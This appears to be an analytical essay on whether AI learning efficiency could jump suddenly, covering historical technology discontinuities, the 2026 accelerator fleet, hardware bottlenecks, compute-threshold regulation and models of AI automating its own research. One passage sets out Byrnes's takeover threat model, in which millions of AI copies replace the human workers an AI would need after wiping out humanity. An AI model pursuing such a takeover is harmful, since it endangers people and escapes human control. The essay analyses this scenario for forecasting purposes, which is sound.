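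If AI efficiency triples every year, a 1,000-fold gain equals 6.3 years of progress, too few for AI Impacts to count it as even a ten-year jump. A 100-year jump would require a gain of 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. The size of the gain matters more than the number of years for what existing hardware could suddenly do, and only nuclear weapons in this table come close to the thousandfold gain Byrnes has in mind.

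The size of a jump also depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was accelerating along a steeper curve. The steeper curve fits the record of naval ships better.

A narrow measure can also create a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. By contrast, penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, because treatment was already improving quickly.

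Jumps were most common in measures that few people were trying to maximise for their own sake. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, including less certain ones, for product features such as the size of ships, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its main job had only two jumps in total. A plausible explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

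AI companies care a great deal about how much ability they get from their compute, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in efficiency. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace lists how effort affects the smoothness of progress as an open question.

The estimated rate of jumps also depends on which technologies are compared. Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looked at 50 technologies without selecting them for jumps, and estimated that 8% to 24% had a big one. In the discussion, a member of AI Impacts noted that the list included categories as broad as robotics and as narrow as condoms. A broad category contains many trends, any of which could jump, so the rate for a single trend is probably lower.

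### Well-funded searches and missing theories

Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years, but gives four exceptions in *Foom & Doom 1*: wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably nuclear chain reactions, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the hands than usual.

None of these closely resembles the search for better AI. Wheeled suitcases needed no scientific advance, and nobody had made a large research effort to invent them. Bitcoin came from a small, poorly funded field, and its commercial value became clear only afterwards. The torpedo bat is a little closer, since professional baseball is rich and teams measure hitting carefully, but research into bat shape received far less money than AI research does.

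Nuclear weapons attracted enormous spending only after the crucial discovery. Physicists began to take them seriously around 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, to build them. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody could have produced a chain reaction before the necessary physics was known, and argues that AI could likewise be missing some understanding that the next method requires. The analogy is fair for a field before its key discovery, but nuclear weapons aren't an example of a well-funded search that overlooked a large gain for years.

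High-temperature superconductors are a better precedent for Byrnes's argument, although he doesn't mention them. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and researchers had a clear goal of raising that temperature. According to AI Impacts, the record rose by about 0.4 degrees a year from 1911. Physicists thought the leading theory, published in 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached about that limit, which was surprising more because of the theory than because of the size of the increase. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

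Experts had therefore pursued a clear goal for 75 years and missed a whole class of better materials, partly because they trusted a theory that seemed to rule those materials out. The record then quadrupled in about two years. Byrnes expects a similar timetable for AI, but a much larger gain. The first ceramic also alerted other researchers, who quickly joined in. Faster progress often follows a jump. AI Impacts noticed sharp changes of pace in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

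Research on language models has more in common with work on chess programs and transatlantic cable capacity, two areas where the survey found smooth trends. Many well-funded groups compete on clear measures, and they can usually find another small improvement. The search for the brain's learning algorithm is more like research on superconductivity before 1986, because neuroscientists still disagree about what the layers of the cortex do.

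The lack of a theory doesn't by itself imply that finding one would bring a huge gain. Nuclear weapons made a 2,000-fold jump because there was almost nothing between chemical and nuclear energy, and nobody has found a comparable gap between poor and excellent learning algorithms. Networks with less data or fewer weights generally still learn, but less well. So a jump in AI seems more likely to resemble the one in aviation than the one in explosives.

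## What installed accelerators could do with a sudden gain

Companies could try a much more efficient learning algorithm without first building new hardware because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, the scaling up is already done. How much the algorithm could achieve in its first weeks therefore depends on the accelerators companies already own and how well those chips suit it.

### The fleet in late 2026

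Epoch AI counts different accelerators in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of them were running. The total had tripled during the year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report slightly slower growth, in which the capacity added each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. Extending these trends gives 50 to 60 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2026, with roughly 40 million running.

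The largest single site by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, and that Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene would each reach about 1.0 million by November. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The site with the most electrical capacity in early November was the one in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The accelerators at a site don't necessarily all work on one training run.

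The largest buyers are still expanding. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Epoch AI put worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Spending may not keep rising at this pace, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows five of the largest buyers on course to spend more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. But as long as the fleet triples every year, a discovery made a year later can be applied to three times as much hardware.

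### How long training would take

The time a training run takes is

time = training compute / (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP/s and a training run achieves 40% of that. The 10^15 figure is cautious for an H100, whose top speed at 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as high, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. 100,000 chips would then perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and complete the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime in 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

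| Training compute | Ten chips | 100,000 chips | 1.1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | 58 days | 8 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 10^24 FLOP (one human lifetime) | 8 years | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| 10^27 FLOP (a thousand lifetimes) | 7,900 years | 290 days | 26 days |

The first row comes from *Foom & Doom 1*, in which Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI will need 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Byrnes doesn't defend the guess but points out that LSTMs and transformers have different scaling laws, so the curves for today's models may not apply to a very different algorithm. That is a good reason to distrust predictions based on those curves, but it doesn't show that the new algorithm would need less compute.

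If the single gaming GPU that Byrnes has in mind sustained 10^14 FLOP/s, it would need more than six years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The two guesses are compatible, but a team that wanted results within months would need something like the ten data-centre chips in the table.

The last row matters most for Greenblatt's view. Even with a method 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, the largest existing site could complete the training run in under a month. At DeepSeek-V3's training cost of about $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, the run would cost around $2 billion.

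### How many brain equivalents the fleet could run

Once a system has learned, its owners can run many copies. With 40 million chips at 40% of 10^15 FLOP/s, and 10^15 FLOP/s for each brain, the fleet could run 16 million human-speed copies. If they worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 67 million people with a 40-hour week. The answer moves a great deal with the assumptions:

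| Assumption changed | Brain equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 16 million |
| A brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.6 billion |
| A brain needs 10^14 FLOP/s | 160 million |
| A brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s | 160,000 |
| Chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run twice as fast | 32 million |
| Chips achieve 1% of their top speed | 400,000 |
| Only the largest site takes part | 440,000 |

The number of human-level systems that installed accelerators could run varies ten-thousandfold across Carlsmith's main range for how much computation the brain needs, but by less than a factor of two with uncertainty about the size of the fleet. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of such systems. The fleet could run about that many with 8-bit arithmetic if a brain needs 10^14 FLOP/s.

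Byrnes uses this number to answer a common objection to the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, which is that the AI would also destroy itself because nobody would be left to run the power grid or the chip factories. Byrnes thinks hundreds of millions of copies, available from the start, could take over that work after very little preparation. This would be much harder to believe with 160,000 copies.

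### What would slow the hardware down

These calculations assume that accelerators can run any algorithm equally well and are free of other work. In practice, five obstacles would delay a jump by very different lengths of time. The estimates below are rough judgements for a method that needs about as much compute as the brain or less.

| Obstacle | Delay for a company with 100,000 chips | Delay for a team with ten chips |
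|---|---|---|
| Memory and bandwidth | Days to weeks | Years, unless the method needs far fewer weights than the brain has synapses |
| Chips suited to dense arithmetic | Days to weeks | Years |
| Learning in sequence | Days to months, or years if it needs real-time experience | The same |
| Tests at intermediate scale | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| Capacity already in use | Days for training, months for running millions of copies | Days |

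#### Memory and bandwidth

A program that stores one byte for each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses needs 100 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights would take 1,250 H100s. Large companies already divide models among many chips, so dividing this one would take them some weeks of engineering. Ten H100s could hold less than 1% of the weights, so Byrnes's small-scale route works only if most synapses store nothing that a program would have to keep.

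Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, is a separate limit. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it has to perform roughly 300 operations on each byte to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s. Language model training reaches this ratio by applying the same weights to many tokens at once. A brain-like system that applied each weight to one signal at a time might perform only 1 to 100 operations per byte, and the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data.

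Memory also limits the number of copies. Copies that share the same weights can run from a single stored set, as copies of a language model do. But if each copy keeps learning and stores its own 10^14 weights, the fleet has room for only about 32,000 copies instead of 16 million. If learning changes one weight in a thousand, each copy needs only about 100 gigabytes of its own and the fleet has room for 32 million, so memory is no longer the tighter limit.

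AI hardware is getting better at inference. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their FLOP/s. On this kind of measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

#### Chips suited to dense arithmetic

Accelerators are fastest when they multiply large, full tables of numbers. In the brain, only a small fraction of synapses carry a signal at any moment. A program that copied this pattern would skip most of the arithmetic, but it would have to fetch scattered items from memory, which accelerators do badly.

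Suppose the chips achieve 1% of their top speed instead of 40%. Training with 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips then takes 12 days instead of 7 hours, a delay that would matter little to a large company. With ten chips and Byrnes's lower estimate of training compute, it takes more than six years instead of 58 days. Designing and manufacturing a more suitable chip would also take years. Inefficient hardware therefore favours the owners of large clusters, who can start immediately despite the waste.

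#### Learning that must happen in sequence

More chips help only if they can work at the same time. Language models learn from millions of tokens at each step, so developers can divide the work among many chips. A child learns from one stream of experience, in which earlier events affect how the child understands later ones.

A learner that has to go through a billion seconds of experience in order, at 100 steps per second, must take 10^11 steps. If each step takes 10 microseconds, training lasts 12 days, however many chips are available. At 100 microseconds it lasts nearly four months, and at a millisecond more than three years. Reading all of an H100's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so a learner that did this at every step would need 76 years and would be slower than a person. To avoid this, the developers would have to spread the weights over many more chips or read only the active weights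 at each step.

This limit would disappear if many copies could learn separately and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do but software might. The delay would be longest for a system that had to practise in the physical world or with real people, because accelerators can't speed those up. Learning from simulations, videos and books would avoid much of this delay, and a system that learned as quickly as people do might then need little real practice. Byrnes observes that somebody piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours.

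#### Tests at intermediate scale

A company would want evidence that a new method worked before giving it the largest cluster. If the full run needed 10^24 FLOP, trial runs with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of that compute would take less than an hour in total on 100,000 chips. Engineers would need far longer to find faults, adjust settings and rewrite software to run on thousands of chips. OpenAI, for example, took about four months to go from o1 to o3.

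Small tests are also a poor guide to a method whose performance depends on scale. A careful developer would need more time to check whether the system was safe, though the hardware would not cause that delay.

#### Capacity already in use

Accelerators were scarce in 2026, although the word "overhang" suggests idle machines. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30%. The new method would have to take accelerators from paying customers or other research.

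This is a small problem for a training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and had divided its compute that year about equally between research and serving customers. A seven-hour run on 100,000 chips would use less than an eighth of its research compute during those hours. Running millions of copies would be more disruptive because it would occupy most of the world's fleet. Owners have existing contracts, but they also sell to whoever pays most. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all 300,000 H100 equivalents of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If the copies earned more than chatbots do, whoever ran them could buy or rent much of the fleet within months.

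Meeting demand beyond the existing fleet's capacity would take longer, because it would require new data centres and more chips. The fastest builders take up to two years to turn empty land into a working data centre, and chip factories take longer to expand.

### A thousandfold saving on paper

A mathematical discovery in 2026 shows how much a theoretical speedup can differ from the speedup on a real chip. Most of the compute in neural networks goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications. In October, OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 operations when n is very large, and in November it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

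Ignoring constants, the new method should save a factor of

n^3 / n^2.25 = n^0.75

which is 1,000 for n = 10,000. This is a realistic size, since GPT-3's internal matrices were 12,288 numbers wide. A true saving of 1,000 would be more than twice Greenblatt's 400-fold example of a large jump.

But the exponent describes only how the work grows with n. The number of operations is c × n^2.25 for some constant c, so the new method does less work than the schoolbook one only when c is smaller than n^0.75. At n = 10,000, it does a tenth of the work if c is 100, and the same amount if c is 1,000. If c is a million, n must exceed 10^8 for the new method to do less work, and a single matrix of that size, with two bytes per number, would fill the memory of 250,000 H100s.

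The theorem doesn't show whether the method is faster at n = 10,000, and the heavy overheads of earlier fast methods are discouraging. The simplest of them, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, splits each matrix into quarters and combines the pieces using seven multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this down to single numbers should reduce the computation for n = 10,000 by a factor of nearly six. But accelerators are inefficient on tiny pieces, so a programmer might stop after two rounds, which reduces the computation by a factor of only 1.3 before counting the extra additions.

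Even if a fast method had no constant-factor overhead, an H100 would lose most of the thousandfold saving. At n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes about 2 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. Reading the two matrices and writing the answer, at two bytes per number, takes 0.18 milliseconds, so the chip could finish at most about 11 times sooner. Training also includes other work, so if matrix multiplication took up 90% of the time, making it instantaneous would speed up the whole run only tenfold. Fast methods also tend to magnify rounding errors, which is a drawback on chips that rely on low-precision numbers for speed.

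So the proof gives no reason to expect a sudden gain in training efficiency unless a version of the method works in tests on real accelerators. If such a version exists, the gain could spread within weeks, because OpenAI has published the method and developers could add it to shared software libraries.

The comparison only partly weakens Byrnes's case. An asymptotic result describes only what happens as n grows, but the brain is efficient at a practical size, with all constant factors included. However, it runs on hardware in which each synapse both stores a weight and uses it. An H100 has to move the weight from memory before using it, so part of the brain's advantage may not carry over to a chip.

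### Which comes first, the huge cluster or the ten chips?

In Greenblatt's scenario, the first powerful version runs on a huge cluster more than a year before a gaming GPU is enough, whereas in Byrnes's scenario a few chips are enough from the start.

The order determines the size of the overhang. If the first version that works needs the largest cluster in the world, its developers have no spare hardware, so further progress depends on better algorithms and new data centres. If ten chips are enough, Colossus 2 alone has over 100,000 times the hardware the method needs, and its owner could use it as soon as the software was ready. Byrnes's order therefore produces a much sharper change, even if the final algorithm is the same.

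It also determines whether rules based on training compute can work. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. In Greenblatt's order, a first version that took 10^27 FLOP would be well above both. Regulators would also have few developers to watch. By Epoch AI's median estimates, only four laboratories had about a million H100 equivalents or more at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had around 600,000. One of China's largest sites has 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and would need about a year to train that first version.

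If efficiency then improved threefold a year, the compute needed would fall from 10^27 FLOP to the EU's threshold in a little over four years. But Greenblatt says only that the huge cluster will come more than a year before the gaming GPU. If the compute needed fell steadily from 10^27 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP in one year, it would drop below the EU's threshold after about five months, barely enough time to write a new rule.

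If events follow the order Byrnes describes, the compute thresholds would not apply to the first system. A training run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is 1/500 of the EU's threshold and 1/5,000 of California's, and would cost about $40,000 at DeepSeek's price. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover GPT-3, which was trained in 2020 with fifteen times as much compute, and many harmless research projects since then.

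Byrnes's estimate that tens of thousands of actors could train such a system is low if hardware is the only limit. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If others still own 29% of a fleet of 40 million chips, they have enough for more than a million sets of ten. The only real barrier would then be knowledge of the method, and it would last only until somebody published or leaked the method.

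Rules would therefore have to cover the research itself, which consists of people experimenting with toy models and posting papers and code online. Byrnes thinks such rules are so unlikely that they aren't worth discussing. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against large language models help researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful. These researchers can present themselves as allies of the safety movement, and many already describe their work in terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". Byrnes believes that they are mostly sincere, and that they will convince regulators as well as themselves.

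Large data centres would still matter after a small-scale success, perhaps more than Byrnes allows. If each human-speed copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, a team that trained a system on ten chips could run only about four copies on them, while Colossus 2 could run 440,000. Regulators who couldn't prevent the training might still limit how many copies anyone ran, by requiring cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips and for what purpose. That would offer little protection against a system that was dangerous even in a handful of copies, or one that could break into other people's computers.

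## Models in which AI speeds up its own research

Efficiency could also jump without any single large discovery. Automated researchers might find the same small improvements that people would have found, only much faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which AI can do all the research that goes into improving AI. Better software then provides more and better researchers, who improve the software further, and progress accelerates on existing chips. The argument doesn't require AI's abilities to jump at any point. Developers would add each gain to their mainstream models, as Greenblatt expects, but to outsiders the result could look much like a jump.

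### How the returns to research set the pace

The central quantity in these models is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Companies now meet this rising requirement by hiring people and buying chips. After full automation, each doubling of efficiency would also double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The time per doubling would therefore change each time by a factor of

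2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes four months:

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 month | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 2.5 months | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
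| 0.8 | 8 months | 19 months | 8 years |
| 0.6 | 25 months | 21 years | 57 years |

With r at 2, the last five doublings take two months and raise efficiency 32-fold. The same gain would take more than three years at a rate of threefold a year. The two-month gain would therefore count as a jump, though no single step is larger than a doubling. The formula gives infinite efficiency after less than 14 months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

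With r at 0.8, efficiency rises about sixfold in the first year and then more slowly. The full gain takes longer than the 6.3 years it would take at a steady threefold a year, because the model holds the number of chips fixed, while the steady trend has depended on companies adding researchers and chips every year.

Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, partly because they count research effort differently. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses yearly growth rates (in natural logarithms) of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for research staff and 1.3 for research compute. Dividing software growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.3. If compute counts for two thirds of the effort and staff for one third, r is about 0.96. Automating research without adding chips increases only the staff part, which cuts the effective return to about a third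 of that, or roughly 0.3.

All these estimates of r come from a period when research effort grew a few-fold a year. Economists first built such models for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Automation might multiply research effort by orders of magnitude in a short time, and nobody knows whether the estimates would still apply.

### Compute for experiments

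One of the strongest objections to this kind of acceleration is that research would run short of compute, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A million AI researchers can't run more large experiments than a few hundred people could with the same chips, although they might choose better ones. The problem is worse if Josephson is right that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

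Scale-dependent innovations are a further difficulty because their benefit stops growing when training runs do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. In the table, lowering r from 1.2 to 0.6 lengthens the time from two years to 57. Forethought generally expects acceleration but concedes that this effect could very plausibly block it.

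Limited compute can therefore stop acceleration by bringing r below 1. Progress would continue because companies would keep buying chips, and automated research could still be much faster than today's research without continually speeding up.

### Data

Data shortages look less serious. Part of software progress is getting the same ability from less data, so it doesn't require larger datasets, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But Forethought identifies two real problems.

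AI systems that do AI research will at first know current methods from a huge human literature of tutorials, forum answers and code. When they invent something as new as the transformer, no such literature will exist, and a learner with poor sample efficiency can't master a technique from a handful of papers. An AI that matches people at research on transformers may fall behind them on its own inventions until it has generated enough examples to learn from. Developers have improved data quality largely by collecting what human experts already know. To go beyond the best experts, AI would also have to construct better examples itself, which takes more thought and compute.

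Forethought expects the need for data to slow progress but not prevent acceleration, because it would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. If every doubling took 50% longer with r at 2, the 1,024-fold gain would take 20 months instead of 13, and each doubling would still be shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data made the whole process take more than twice as long. This depends on that proportion staying constant. If each new generation of methods were harder to teach with artificial examples than the last, the effect would be the same as a lower r. A lack of data could also delay the start, since few records exist of skills such as choosing a promising research question.

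Another objection is that excellent automated AI researchers would still lack practice at most other work, much of which has no data to learn from. Forethought answers that these researchers would first develop a learning algorithm as sample-efficient as a person. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, the system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from in each occupation. This answer assumes that automated research reaches brain-level sample efficiency, and the published trends in compute efficiency are weak evidence for that.

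### Dividing the work

The usual models also assume that a laboratory can always benefit from more researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but if two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks and combine their results. Some work also has to happen in order, because the outcome of one training run determines what to try in the next.

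A fixed limit on how many AI researchers a laboratory can use would slow progress considerably. Suppose r is 2, but the laboratory can never use more than eight times as many AI researchers as it had at the start. The doubling time falls from 4 months to 1.4, then rises to 11 months by the tenth doubling. The 1,024-fold gain takes 44 months.

Trammell expects the limit to rise as developers build better tools for coordinating AI agents. If it rises as fast as the number of researchers, the simple model still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, progress accelerates more gently. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate just once. Researchers have barely studied whether the limit is more likely to slow acceleration or prevent it. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of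 agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

### What laboratories observed in 2026

By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at several leading laboratories. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of it by May, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

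In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) discussed why eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research value. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the researcher would finish the same work only 1.8 times as fast. METR guesses that research and development as a whole will double in speed when individual researchers are about 3.5 times as productive.

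Google DeepMind's experience in October fits this. The safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and found that humans remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

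In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements are compatible, because AI could contribute a great deal to research while progress stays on trend if improvements are getting harder to find. The October finding is better evidence about pace, since the chief executive's remark in an interview was not a measurement.

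The most direct evidence of acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other laboratories, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

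According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, so the finding suggests that the speedup is ahead of at least one prominent gradualist's forecast. But it is weak evidence about r, because a useful new tool could double the pace once even if r were well below 1. Evidence that r exceeds 1 would have to show the pace continuing to rise without more chips, and Anthropic's research compute was not fixed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

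### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

After arguing for a year and a half that language models lack basic learning abilities, Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027. Patel based this forecast on METR's findings and on AI's rapid progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers, especially mathematics. This evidence doesn't show that models have become more sample-efficient. The forecast instead depends on automated research fitting many years of progress into one.

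The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put the same chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge. Even Erdil's 20% is too high for a government or laboratory to sensibly ignore.

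### Would automated researchers find the missing insight?

Many people who expect fast automated research think it would also produce new learning methods. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that better sample efficiency will probably require new paradigms, and that Forethought's Tom Davidson expects these to come quickly. Forethought suggests that AI companies could run massive parallel searches for new paradigms.

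Automated researchers would be improving language models at the same time, so the size of any jump depends on which of the two efforts speeds up more. Suppose language models are 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and improve threefold a year, and that people would find a method that closes the remaining gap in four years:

| Ordinary improvements | Search for the new method | Discovery comes after | Size of the jump |
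|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | Human pace | 4 years | 12-fold |
| 5 times faster | 5 times faster | 10 months | 12-fold |
| 2 times faster | 5 times faster | 10 months | 172-fold |
| 5 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 years | None, because the gap closes first |

If automation speeds up all research equally, the jump comes sooner but its size doesn't change. Automation supports Byrnes's case for a sudden jump only if AI is better at finding radical ideas than at making ordinary improvements.

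The best available test suggests that AI models of mid-2026 are poor at inventing new training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique, using 3,000 GPU-hours each. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper still couldn't fully match its results.

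This is a single task, and Owen and Bye note that AI is improving exceptionally fast at such work. Agents have already made small gains in the NanoGPT contest, where the goal is a number they can check after every run. But a radically different method may perform badly for a long time before it performs well, so agents looking for one have less feedback to guide them. Trammell adds that copies of one model share the same biases, which limits how many different ideas a large team of them will try.

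A search by AI would also change where the discovery happens. Byrnes, who sees language models only as research tools, expects a small group of people to make the discovery with little compute. If AI agents do the searching, the laboratories with the most chips will have the most researchers, which fits Greenblatt's picture better. The period after the discovery could still be short. AI researchers would begin with no literature on the new method, but once the method learned as efficiently as a person, a system built on it could master its own design from a few papers.
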